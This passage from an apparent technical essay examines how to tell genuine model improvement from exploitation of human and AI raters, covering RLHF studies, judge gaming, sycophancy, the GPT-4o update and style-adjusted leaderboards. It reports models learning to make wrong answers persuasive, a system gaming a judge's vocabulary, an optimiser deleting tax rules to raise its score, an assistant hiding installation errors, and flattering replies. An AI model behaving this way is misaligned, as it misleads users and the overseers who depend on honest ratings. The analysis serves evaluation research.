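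As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models directly on true correctness, using the answer key for QuALITY and the full set of tests for APPS. Raters then judged answers to 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness rose this time, but approval rose only slightly or even fell, so approval alone would not have shown the improvement. The false positive rate rose much less than with the imperfect rewards. On QuALITY, the training had not rewarded good explanations, and the model's weak explanations left many raters unsure.

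### The dispute over the training set-up

In December 2025, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argued in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that faults in the training set-up had produced much of this result. They repeated the training on QuALITY with the general reward and, as in the original, the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. But their trained models gave a single letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The published starting model, which had not yet gone through RLHF, already answered B in 88.5% of cases.

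A possible reason is that the code cut every story off after 482 tokens, while the average passage has about 5,000. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the shortened stories still contained enough information to settle the question, and it answered no for roughly 87% of them. The reward model received the question, the two options and the argument but none of the story, so it could not distinguish a real quotation from an invented one. A model trained this way usually cannot work out the right answer, and gets no reliable reward when it does.

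They then fixed the set-up by switching to a newer model, Llama 3.1, which could take in a whole story, and giving the story to the reward model as well. They also had the model reason before it answered and rewrote the reward model's instructions. Accuracy now rose from 49% to 72% during training. In the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%, the rate expected from guessing between two options.

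It is less clear which repair made the difference. Chandna and colleagues did another run with the new model and instructions, but shortened the stories again and withheld them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the missing text seems to explain why the model failed to improve. But the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. Either the newer model or the new instructions had been enough to remove it, and they did not test the two separately. Their evidence therefore does not fully support their claim that the missing text was entirely responsible for the pattern.

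They also did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows how many of the repaired model's wrong answers raters would approve. The model still gets 28% of questions wrong, and its arguments for those answers may have become more persuasive too. They did not retrain with the task-specific reward either, although its reward model also was not given the story.

For programming, they inspected the code and tested the starting model, but did not rerun the training. About a third of the problem descriptions exceeded the length limit, and the programs were limited to 384 tokens. The limit on programs may have encouraged dense code, which would help explain why raters found the trained model's programs hard to follow. They would still be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the programming result.

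According to Chandna and colleagues, the original team considers the reward model's flaws intrinsic to the design. The team argues that a reward model without the story simulates people who have no time to check a long text. In its reply, the team adds that shortened inputs are common in popular training software, and that nobody prompted or rewarded the model to deceive people.

The last point is fair, but the comparison with hurried people is weaker. The raters in the experiment had the passage for three minutes, so the reward model had considerably less information than the people it was meant to represent. The paper described its training as a standard procedure without mentioning either limitation, so readers could not judge how typical that training was.

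The control shows that the training code could raise correctness when the reward tracked it. But an answer-key reward does not depend on the story, so the control cannot separate the effect of imitating human raters from the effect of withholding the text.

The count of 9.3 extra wrong approvals per hundred answers remains valid for the two models that the raters judged. But it is a poor estimate of how much exploitation RLHF usually causes, because this model had little opportunity to become more accurate. If a model cannot become more accurate, any gain in ratings must come from something else. Anyone who finds a flat reference score should therefore check that the model had the information it needed to improve. Here, counting how often the model answered A and B would have shown within minutes that something was wrong.

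### Comparisons that do not use the same answers

The system Wahi ran in a working commercial setting is a looser example of the procedure. It had to decide whether a clause broke the rules, quote the relevant words and explain the problem, and an AI judge compared each explanation with a human reviewer's. The system learned the judge's vocabulary, and its rewritten instructions made every explanation begin with a stock preamble full of terms the judge favoured. This raised the pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% with no change in precision.

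Wahi concludes that the gain came entirely from wording. That is probably true of most of it, but the unchanged precision cannot establish this because precision does not measure explanations. The same paper reports that this type of judge had been failing sound explanations that lacked an expected phrase, so some of the extra passes may have gone to explanations that already deserved to pass. Human reviewers would have to grade the explanations from before and after the change to find out.

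The numbers are also less reliable than they appear. The paper gives no figure for precision, and its pass rates come from single runs. A single set would need at least 65 cases to produce both 23.1% and 80.0%, but the test sets with this kind of judge had fewer than 20 cases each, so either the percentages combine several test sets or the judge assessed different numbers of explanations before and after.

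An older study had a similar weakness. In early 2023, many groups were training freely available models to imitate ChatGPT, and some reported that their models nearly matched it. For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) built such models and had about 70 crowd workers compare the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts. The workers rated around 70% of the imitation models' answers as equal or better.

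On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the smaller imitation model's score fell from 17% to 10% after imitation training, and the larger one's fell from 20% to 15%. ChatGPT scored 31%. The models had picked up ChatGPT's manner. According to GPT-4, the share of their answers with an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. GPT-4 also judged overall quality, and its ratings followed the same trends as the crowd workers', so comparing human and AI ratings would not have revealed the drop in accuracy.

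But the crowd workers rated answers to general prompts, not the answers to Natural Questions. On the general prompts, Gudibande and colleagues saw a real improvement, because the original models often failed to follow instructions and the imitation models stayed on task. The study shows that ratings can be high even as factual accuracy falls, but it doesn't separate the effect of style on the ratings from the effect of following instructions. That would have required a reference score for the rated answers.

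### When the reference measure is wrong

Answer keys contain mistakes, and a program can pass 34 tests and still fail in use. How such errors in the independent measure affect the comparison depends on whether they are related to the rater's errors.

Take unrelated mistakes first. The approval equation also applies to a reference, which accepts some share of the correct answers (its *sensitivity*) and rejects some share of the wrong ones (its *specificity*). If both rates are the same for the old and new versions, then

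measured change = true change × (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

If a reference measure has 95% sensitivity and 90% specificity, a real gain of 10 points appears as 8.5. An analyst who knows both rates can recover the true gain by dividing the measured gain by 0.85.

Random mistakes of this kind also make real improvement look like exploitation. If accuracy rises from 50% to 60% while raters still approve 80% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones, approval rises by 4 points, all of it due to competence. But when the three-term equation is calculated with the imperfect reference, only 2.9 points are attributed to competence. The other 1.1 are attributed to changes in the approval rates, although those rates never changed.

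Mistakes that the reference shares with the rater have the opposite effect. Suppose accuracy stays at 50% while approval rises from 60% to 70%, entirely because raters accept more wrong answers. The reference also marks some of these wrong answers as correct, 5 of every 100 answers from the old version and 10 of every 100 from the new one. Measured accuracy then rises from 55% to 60%, and the share of rightly approved answers also seems to rise by 5 points, so half of the gain in approval looks like competence even though all of it comes from exploitation. The correction formula does not help here, because the reference's specificity is lower for the new version.

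A rater and a reference are likely to share mistakes when they have a common origin. If the answer key for baking questions comes from a popular but mistaken cookbook, raters who learned from that book will agree with it. AI systems create the same risk. In Wahi's code-quality project, senior engineers scored 15 of the 54 items, and a model calibrated against their scores labelled the other 39. The project's AI judge gave four out of five to a software library that contained working passwords and silently discarded errors, and it praised the error handling as defensive. If the labelling model also overrated tidy-looking code, it would agree with the judge on items like this one, and the agreement would count as accuracy.

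Faulty labels do further damage if the optimiser has access to them. In the contract system, a program that converted reviewers' comments into labels marked a clause as acceptable whenever certain text was missing. One agreement lacked tax clauses that the law required. The system correctly flagged this, but its answer counted as a mistake because of the faulty label. The optimiser then deleted the tax rules from the system's instructions, which raised the measured score but made the system worse.

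A check of the reference needs to include a random sample of answers that the raters approved and the reference marked correct, examined by someone with better evidence than the raters or the reference had. Analysts naturally begin with the answers on which the two disagree. This is a good way to find random mistakes, but it cannot reveal mistakes that the raters and the reference share, because those occur only where they agree.

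## Having the same answers judged by a better-informed rater

Many requests, such as one for advice on a quarrel with a sister, have no answer key or hidden tests, and checking an answer to the dough question would require baking. An analyst can still collect a second set of ratings for the same answers, from raters who differ from the first group in one respect. Because the answers stay the same, any change in the rated gain must come from the raters or from chance.

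The second group of raters might have an hour instead of three minutes, access to sources, or training in the subject. If the original raters were users whom the answers flattered, third parties might replace them. The original raters might also judge the answers again a week later, when they know how well the advice worked, such as how a loaf of bread turned out.

Raters can also get help from AI models. A critic model lists possible mistakes in an answer, while in a debate two models argue for opposite verdicts. Either is useful when it points to something the rater can check, such as an input on which a program fails. A critic that only sounds confident can persuade raters without making them better informed. A critic trained on the same data as the model being judged may also miss the same mistakes.

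It helps to change one condition at a time. If the second group of raters has both more expertise and more time, a smaller gain still suggests exploitation, but the developer won't know whether to hire experts or give the usual raters more time.

### How to interpret a change in the gain

Suppose four different updates to a model each raise hurried raters' approval by 4 percentage points. Half of the old version's answers were correct. Hurried raters approved 80% of its correct answers and 40% of its wrong ones, while better-informed raters approved 90% and 10%.

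| What the update did | Change in accuracy | Gain with hurried raters | Gain with informed raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made more answers correct | +10 | +4 | +8 |
| Made wrong answers more convincing, mostly to hurried raters | 0 | +4 | +1 |
| Made more answers correct, and wrong ones more convincing to hurried raters | +5 | +4 | +4 |
| Made wrong answers more convincing to everyone | 0 | +4 | +4 |

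With hurried raters, each additional correct answer from the first update adds 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 approvals. With informed raters, it adds 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. A gain due only to competence should therefore grow as the raters improve, so checking only that the gain persists is too weak a test.

When better-informed raters judge the same answers, most of the gain from the second update disappears because they catch the mistakes that the update made more convincing. The last two updates get identical ratings, although only one made the model more accurate. A gain that persists is weaker evidence of real improvement than a gain that shrinks is of exploitation, because both groups of raters may share a weakness.

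A gain can also shrink for reasons other than exploitation of rater weaknesses. If the experts are careless, or guess because the subject is so hard, they distinguish right answers from wrong ones less well than the first group, and even a real gain looks smaller. An analyst can test for this by planting answers with known mistakes and checking that the experts catch more of them than the first group does. The two groups may also apply different standards. For example, professional bakers might mark down a patient explanation that a beginner needs. Both groups should therefore work from the same written instructions.

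The comparison takes more ratings than one might expect. The margin of error on the difference between the two groups' win rates is again about 1.96 × √(q/n), where q is now the share of the n pairs on which the groups disagree. With 500 pairs and 30% disagreement, the margin is ±4.8 percentage points. Reducing it to ±3 points takes nearly 1,300 pairs.

### Crowd workers and experts on flawed answers

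Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, used answers with planted errors. GPT-4 wrote six types of answer to each of 40 general questions, with one version of about 100 words and another of about 50 for each type. Some answers were correct, some contained small factual errors such as an invented name, and some gave absurd advice, such as drinking ten cups of coffee a day to relieve stress. Others had spelling or grammar mistakes. The researchers edited answers in which GPT-4 had not followed its instructions.

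In all, 377 crowd workers compared the answers in pairs. Twenty experts compared a sample of 200 of the 5,280 pairs, following the same instructions and spending about two minutes on each. The experts had at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country but were not necessarily specialists in the subject.

The study reports Elo ratings, which work like Bradley-Terry ratings on a different scale. An answer rated D points above another has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)) against it, with a tie counting as half a win. Converting the published ratings gives these expected scores for a long, flawed answer against a short, correct one.

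| Long answer with | Crowd workers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Several major errors | 58% | 31% |
| Several minor errors | 59% | 49% |
| One minor error | 65% | 65% |

In the first row, the flawed answer's advantage becomes a clear disadvantage when experts judge it, as one would expect from exploitation. In the last row, the advantage stays the same. When both answers had about 100 words, experts gave the correct one an expected score of just 54% against an answer with a single minor error, so they probably missed many of these errors too. Both groups may also be right that 50 more words of useful detail outweigh an invented name.

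The expert figures are rough because 200 comparisons allow only about three for each pair of the twelve kinds of answer. The broad reversal on major errors is more believable than any exact percentage.

Asking the crowd workers to rate accuracy separately did not help much. They rated short answers with several major errors 955 for accuracy, and short correct answers 963. Better instructions seem to be a poor substitute for better-informed raters.

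Confident wording produces a similar problem. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) instructed several models to answer either cautiously or authoritatively. One group of crowd workers rated the answers' quality, another marked errors, and a third rated how assertive the answers were. The researchers themselves also marked 300 examples for each type of error.

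Crowd workers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and they missed more of them in assertive answers. They also found more errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer, apparently because cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims. A developer who relied on the crowd workers would have concluded that caution made the models less accurate.

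Rated assertiveness and rated quality had a correlation of 0.68, but this can't show which caused the other, since good answers may sound more assured. The comparison of error marks is better evidence, although the researchers who made the marks knew what they were testing and acknowledge that their marks are not strictly unbiased.

The same study shows why asking a rater a more specific question does not provide an independent check. To test attention, the researchers sometimes showed crowd workers an answer to a different question. The workers were more likely to mark these answers as factually wrong, although they had been instructed to judge the facts regardless of the request. Their poor overall impression had probably affected their judgment of the facts.

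### Raters who see only part of the work

Extra time and expertise help little if the rater can't see what went wrong. AI agents now run commands, search the web and edit files, and the user may see only a short summary. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what training on ratings does in this situation.

In their model, the rater sees an incomplete record, forms a belief about what probably happened and rates the work by its expected value under that belief. The rating can be too high or too low. *Overestimation error* is the amount by which the apparent value exceeds the true value, or zero if it does not. *Underestimation error* is the same in the other direction. Averaged over many pieces of work,

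apparent value = true value + overestimation − underestimation.

For approve-or-reject ratings, overestimation is the share of answers that are wrong but approved, and underestimation is the share that are correct but rejected. In Wen and colleagues' reading experiment with the general reward, overestimation rose by 9.3 percentage points and underestimation fell by 1.9.

Unless the two tie, the system that looks best to the rater has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the truly best system. By the equation, it must have more overestimation, less underestimation or both. Lang and colleagues call the first case *deceptive inflation*, although it requires no intent to deceive. Overestimation rises, which makes the system look better. In the second case, *overjustification*, underestimation falls in a way that lowers the true value. Their theorem shows that RLHF with unlimited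 comparisons leads to at least one of the two whenever it fails to find a truly best system and no truly best system looks best to the rater. The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same record.

Their example of inflation is an assistant that installs software and can suppress error messages. To illustrate with invented values, installation succeeds half the time, and a success earns 10 points. A failure loses 5 points if the error is visible and 6 if it is hidden, because the user discovers a hidden failure later. Showing errors therefore averages 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 points, and hiding them averages 2.0.

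The rater sees a log that does not mention the program. They think there is a 20% chance of a hidden failure, worth −6, and an 80% chance that the assistant never tried, worth 0. They therefore value the log at 0.2 × (−6) = −1.2 and hiding errors at 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1.2 = 4.4. Hiding errors raises the rated value by 1.9 points but lowers the true value by 0.5. A second rater who can read the full record would report the loss.

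Overjustification can also make a gain shrink. Suppose the software prints nothing when an installation succeeds, and a sceptical rater takes the silence to mean that the assistant skipped the task. The assistant learns to print a long log, which proves its success but wastes the user's time. A rater with the full record would prefer the quiet version. The gain still counts as exploitation because it came from raters mistakenly underrating the old version, even though the new version misled nobody.

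Collecting more ratings from people with the same limited view may not fix either problem. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant would have hidden an error, so even unlimited comparisons cannot reveal how much the user minds the hiding. Lang and colleagues also tested a training method that accounts for the rater's limited view. It found the best behaviour in three of four simulated cases in which ordinary RLHF failed, though they attributed one of the three to luck. The method requires knowing exactly what raters believe, which nobody does in practice.

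Telling raters how a system tends to behave is an easier way to inform them better. Lang and colleagues note that apparent and true value would coincide if the rater knew exactly how the system behaves and reasoned perfectly about it. That is unrealistic, but in the example, a rater only has to believe that more than five in six silent logs conceal a failure for hiding errors to stop improving the system's rating.

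### Replacing the user whom the answer flatters

Even a rater who sees everything may have a reason to judge badly. For example, a user who asks who was right in a quarrel they had will naturally enjoy hearing that they were. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* that both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written flattering answer to a correct one.

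A third party has less reason than the user to be pleased by an answer that takes the user's side. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tests eleven AI models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum, in which the writer described a conflict and readers voted that the writer was at fault. On average, the models said the writer was not at fault in 51% of these cases. The readers heard only one side of each story, so their verdicts can be wrong too, but they had no personal stake.

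The researchers then ran two experiments with 1,604 people in total. In one, participants read about a conflict, saw either a flattering reply or one that agreed with the readers' verdict, and answered from the point of view of the person in the story. In the other, they discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. In both experiments, participants rated the flattering model's replies about 9% higher in quality.

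| Effect of flattering replies | Conflict in a story | Participant's own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Rated quality of the replies | +9% | +9% |
| Belief that one was in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |

For the stories, independent readers had already judged that the person was in the wrong, so the flattering reply earned a higher rating while moving people away from that judgment. The evidence from participants' own conflicts is less clear because nobody established who was at fault. In a 2026 journal version under the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues report three experiments with 2,405 people and again find that flattery made participants less willing to repair the relationship.

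The first experiment also suggests that a stranger's rating isn't automatically independent. Its participants had no part in the conflict, yet they preferred the flattering reply by about the same margin as people who discussed their own lives. They were told to adopt the person's point of view, and that alone may have produced the preference.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) compares three large sets of human choices that differ in who did the rating. An AI grader assessed how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The table gives the chance that raters preferred the more agreeable answer minus the chance that they preferred the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

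| Who chose | All claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|
| Visitors to Chatbot Arena, judging answers to their own questions | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Anthropic's crowd workers, choosing as if they had written the request | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Annotators in five countries, in a project on diverse values | +1.5 | −2.3 |

On moral claims that deserved correction, the people with the most personal stake had by far the strongest preference for agreement. This may be because third parties resist flattery better, but the three groups also judged different questions and answers. A proper comparison would give outsiders the same Arena answers and ask which one treats the claim more fairly.

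Preferences for agreement in the study were often strongest where the user was right, which also weakens the common view that people simply reward flattery. On valid factual claims, for example, they were +14.2 points in Arena and +14.5 among Anthropic's crowd workers. Counting every preference for agreement as exploitation would therefore penalise models for agreeing with users who are right.

### OpenAI's testers and the GPT-4o update

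Users and experts disagreed about the April 2025 GPT-4o update before its release. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had combined a new reward based on users' clicks with several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI later concluded that the combination had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

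Before the release, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving a small share of users the new version while others kept the old one. Users seemed to like the update, based on their clicks, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Staff who knew the company's written rules for model behaviour also talked to the model. Some said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and has since called that the wrong decision.

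The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The testers were in some ways the better-informed raters, since they knew the rules and had no personal problem for the model to flatter them about. But they had different conversations from the users, so OpenAI could not tell whether the two groups would have disagreed about the same answers. It could have found out by taking conversations in which users preferred the new version and asking people who knew the rules to compare the same two answers without knowing which version wrote each. OpenAI now says it will block a launch over such qualitative concerns even when A/B tests look good, and it has added tests for sycophancy.

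### Ratings given after the consequences are known

In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Waiting before asking for a rating can help. A baker who approved a confident diagnosis on Monday may change their mind on Saturday, after a second loaf has failed.

But a later rating is better informed only if the user has learned something in the meantime. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people who received flattering replies trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. A measure of long-term satisfaction based on return visits could therefore reward flattery too. People who decide not to apologise may also never find out that an apology would have worked.

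To get a real hindsight rating, an analyst has to ask about the outcome before asking for the rating, such as whether the bread rose or whether the two sisters are speaking again. Luck affects any single outcome. For example, bread made with dead yeast won't rise even if the advice was good. If users are randomly assigned to the old or new version, luck should average out over many users.

Missing replies are harder to deal with. Suppose 100 people follow the new version's advice and 60 loaves fail. If everyone with a failed loaf ignores the follow-up question, the 40 remaining users will all report success. Analysts should therefore compare how many users replied for each version before comparing what they said.

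### AI judges that score their own answers

Changing the evaluator is cheap when the evaluator is an AI judge, and one common reason to do so is *self-preference*, a tendency of judges to overrate answers that they wrote themselves. It is not enough to observe that a judge scores its own answers highly, because they may be better. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, separate the two explanations with a regression, in simplified form:

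judge's score = leniency + slope × reference score + self-bias (if the judge wrote the answer) + family bias (if a related model wrote it) + error.

The reference score comes from people. Leniency accounts for judges that score every model generously, and the slope measures how closely the judge follows the human scores. Suppose leniency is zero, the slope is 0.8 and the self-bias is 0.25. If people give 0.5 to both the judge's own answer and an unrelated model's, we expect the judge to give 0.65 to its own and 0.40 to the other.

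Nine models answered 596 prompts and judged their own and one another's answers, and three trained people also scored each answer on up to six criteria. The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own answers, while Llama 3 8B underrated its own. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from the same company. The effects were small, but most average scores lay between 0.90 and 1.0, so a difference of 0.02 could change the order of two leading models.

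The regression depends on the quality of the human scores. Suppose that a judge's answers are 0.10 better than the others, and that careless human scoring halves the estimated slope from 0.8 to 0.4. Then 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.04 of the credit those answers deserve is counted as self-bias. Differences in taste can also distort the estimate, for instance if the judge likes long answers more than people do and also writes long ones. Spiliopoulou and colleagues checked for this by adding length to the regression, and their estimates hardly changed. The main results also held when scores from unrelated AI judges replaced the human ones.

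Self-preference affects a comparison of two versions only if the judge favours one more than the other. This can happen if the new version was trained on the judge's own answers and the old one was not. Self-preference can also distort a comparison with a competitor's model.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that earlier studies mistook much ordinary judging error for self-preference. Those studies counted how often a judge voted for its own answer when that answer was worse than a competing one. But a model that could not answer a question may also be a poor judge of other models' answers to it. Roytburg and colleagues therefore replaced the judge's inferior answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question and measured the votes again.

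On reading questions from the QuALITY set, Llama 4 Scout gave its own wrong answers an average vote probability of 35.3% and other models' wrong answers 28.8%, which leaves only 6.5 points for self-preference. Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers 33.5% and other models' 41.1%, so it favoured other models' mistakes on this test. Across the experiments, ordinary judging error accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that the older method would have measured.

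The remaining preference is real for some judges, particularly larger Qwen 2.5 models, which is compatible with the small biases reported in *Play Favorites*. On open-ended tasks, however, other AI models decided which answer was worse, and their mistakes may affect the estimate.

Ordinary judging error can still reward exploitation. A judge that often votes for wrong answers can be fooled by a new version from any company, and switching to another company's judge may not reveal the error. In the comparison by Wu and Aji, GPT-4 and an early Claude model had an agreement score of 0.51 with each other, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Their scores with the human experts were only 0.09 and 0.14, though the experts' many ties and small sample probably lowered both. Even so, if a gain appears with two different AI judges, an analyst should ask well-informed people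 to rate a sample of the same answers before treating the gain as real.

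## Adjusting ratings for length, formatting and tone

Style adjustment needs only old votes and the answers that received them, so an analyst can use it without paying for reference labels or fresh ratings. It estimates from the votes how much an answer gains by being longer or more heavily formatted than its rival, and subtracts that advantage from each model's rating. Several public rankings now do this by default. Treating the adjusted rating as a measure of substance, as people often do, depends on assumptions that an analyst cannot confirm from the votes.

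### The regression

Style adjustment adds a term for each style feature to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …))

Each z is the difference between the two answers in one feature, such as length or the number of headings, and its coefficient γ measures how strongly the votes vary with that difference. A logistic regression estimates the ratings and the coefficients together. It can distinguish wordiness from strength because each model's answers vary in length. If A beats B more often on questions where A's answer is longer, the regression attributes the extra wins to length.

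Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, introduced Arena's version in August 2024. They define the length difference in relative terms:

d = (tokens in A − tokens in B) / (tokens in A + tokens in B)

Comparing a 520-token answer with a 500-token one gives d = 0.02, while comparing a 40-token answer with a 20-token one gives d = 0.33, although both gaps are 20 tokens. Dividing d by its standard deviation across all comparisons gives z, so each coefficient describes the effect of a difference of typical size.

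Suppose a new version's answers have 500 tokens and the old version's have 300. Then d is 200/800, or 0.25. If the standard deviation is also 0.25, z is 1. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives Arena's length coefficient in 2024 as 0.249. Between two otherwise equal models, the longer answer would therefore win 1 / (1 + e^−0.249), or 56.2%, of comparisons.

Multiplying the coefficient by 400 / ln 10, or about 174, converts it to the Elo scale that most rankings use, where the length advantage is 43 points. A new version that wins 58% of comparisons leads by 0.323 in log-odds, or 56 points. Subtracting the 43 points for length leaves 13, equivalent to a 51.8% win rate. By this estimate, length produced about three quarters of the rated gain.

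### Arena's adjustments for style and tone

Li and colleagues asked why GPT-4o-mini ranked higher, and Claude lower, than people's everyday experience suggested. After they adjusted the ratings for length, headers, lists and bold text, the small models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On difficult prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place. Length had the strongest effect, with a coefficient eight times that of lists, the next largest.

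The adjusted ranking has been Arena's default view since May 2025, as Huang and colleagues note, but not everywhere on the site. When Arena added new models to its ranking of AI search tools in August 2025, it noticed that style had different effects there and went back to unadjusted ratings, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. Style coefficients estimated on one kind of task may be wrong for another.

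*Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, published in April 2025 by LMArena (the site's name at the time), extended the method to tone. An AI model sorted the answers in each conversation into five tones, from very negative to very positive, and the regression also included the number of emoji. Grok-3 and Llama-4-Maverick-Experimental, the variant that had put Meta in second place, dropped in the adjusted ranking, while Claude 3.7, which had a more neutral tone, rose.

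Llama 4 is an unusually good test of the method because Arena had established what the variant was for. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised "to optimize for human preference". The adjustment moved the model in the right direction, but Arena published it two weeks after that statement, when the emoji and enthusiasm were already widely known. A variant tuned to voters less conspicuously would have kept its advantage.

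Tone can also be what the user asked for. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, but very negative answers also beat neutral ones 54% of the time. Arena suspects that the very negative answers were mostly responses to requests such as "Roast me". Adjusting for tone takes away some of the credit a model earns for being rude when the user wants rudeness.

### The earlier version for AI judges

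Arena's method builds on one for AI judges. AlpacaEval is an automatic test in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 requests with the answers of a fixed baseline, also GPT-4 Turbo. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's. They fitted

P(judge prefers the model) = logistic(model term + length term + question term),

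where logistic(x) is 1 / (1 + e^−x). The model term measures general strength, and the question term allows for some questions being harder for the baseline than others. The length term is

φ × tanh(length difference / standard deviation of the length difference),

with a separate φ for each model. The tanh function levels off, so the difference between a long answer and a very long one counts for little. To predict the win rate at equal length, one sets the length term to zero and averages the predicted probabilities over all 805 requests.

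Dubois and colleagues tested the method by telling models to be concise or to give as much detail as possible. With these instructions, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own ordinary answers ranged from 22.9% to 64.3% before adjustment and from 41.9% to 51.6% after it. For an older version of GPT-4, the range hardly narrowed, from 13.8 percentage points to 12.2, although the adjustment roughly doubled the win rates of its concise answers. Perhaps the detailed answers were better, or perhaps something else about them raised their win rates and the adjustment didn't account for it.

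Adjusting the win rates also raised their rank correlation with Arena's human ranking from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, though with a p-value of 0.07 the increase could be chance. If the increase is real, the AI judge had overvalued length by more than people do. It doesn't show that the adjusted scores measure competence, because Arena had not yet begun adjusting its own ratings for length. Dubois and colleagues call Arena only a "silver standard".

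A developer could also exploit the adjustment by making a model cut its answers short whenever they are likely to be poor. Because the poor answers would all be short, the regression would attribute the poor results to length, and the adjusted score would describe how the model would do if it answered everything at full length. Dubois and colleagues guard against this with a small penalty on φ, so that the regression attributes poor results to the model first and uses length only to explain what remains.

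### Other arenas, other coefficients

Recent results suggest that preference for length varies between groups of raters, so Arena's coefficient may not apply elsewhere. In *RSI Arena*, run in the autumn of 2026, ten AI agents each trained the same base model to be an assistant, and visitors compared the resulting models. Each agent then received the votes on its own model and had three days to improve it before a second round of voting. The table compares the style coefficients, all in the same units.

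| Feature | Arena, 2024 | RSI Arena, first round | RSI Arena, second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.169 | 0.394 |
| List items | 0.031 | 0.294 | 0.222 |
| Headers | 0.024 | −0.007 | 0.117 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.223 | −0.007 |

With only 795 votes in the first round and 1,096 in the second, chance could explain much of the movement between rounds. The 95% interval for the length coefficient ran from −0.04 to 0.37 in the first round and from 0.24 to 0.56 in the second. Coefficients can also be unstable because long answers tend to have more lists and bold text. The regression then has to divide one shared advantage among several features, and small changes in the data can change the division.

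A much larger data set shows the same problem. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed about 137,000 votes on 116 models from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. A difference of one standard deviation in bold text was associated with 27% higher odds of winning when bold was the only style feature in the regression. The figure fell to 19% when the other formatting features were included, and to 11% when length and wording were added as well. Length itself was associated with 8% higher odds. These percentages are not comparable with the coefficients in the table, because the paper used raw differences between answers instead of relative ones.

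The choice of features to adjust for also affects the ranking. Adjusting for formatting alone moved Mistral Large from 3rd place to 24th. The full adjustment moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. In July 2026, switching on the live Compar:IA ranking's own adjustment moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th.

Zilinskas and colleagues rightly say that these changes are not validated by seeming plausible to anyone who expects GPT-5.3 to lead. For the 38 models that had both, they compared the rankings with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests of ability. The correlation was 0.72 for the raw ranking, 0.70 after adjusting for formatting and 0.64 after the full adjustment. The ranking adjusted for formatting agreed slightly less well than the raw one with all seven capability measures they used. Each of these differences could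 be due to chance, and tests of advanced mathematics may have little to do with everyday questions in French, but none of these results suggests that adjustment made the ranking a better measure of competence.

Expert raters may also be influenced by style. *MedArena* (Wu, Wu et al., 2026) collected 1,571 preferences from clinicians who compared answers to their own medical questions. The preferred answers had a median length of 4,386 characters, compared with 3,804 for the others. In a regression that included model identity and formatting, bold text and lists had detectable effects, but length did not. The paper's conclusion that length contributes little to clinicians' judgments is too strong, because the interval around the length coefficient was wide and formatting may have absorbed part of length's effect.

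They also report a correlation of 0.96 between ratings with and without adjustment, and describe the ranking as stable. Individual models can still move considerably when the correlation is this high. In Compar:IA, the correlation for formatting was 0.985, yet Mistral Large lost 21 places. In the clinicians' ranking, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking fell from first to third. The change in a model's own rating is therefore a better guide to that model's gain than the overall correlation.

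### Adjusting for factual errors instead

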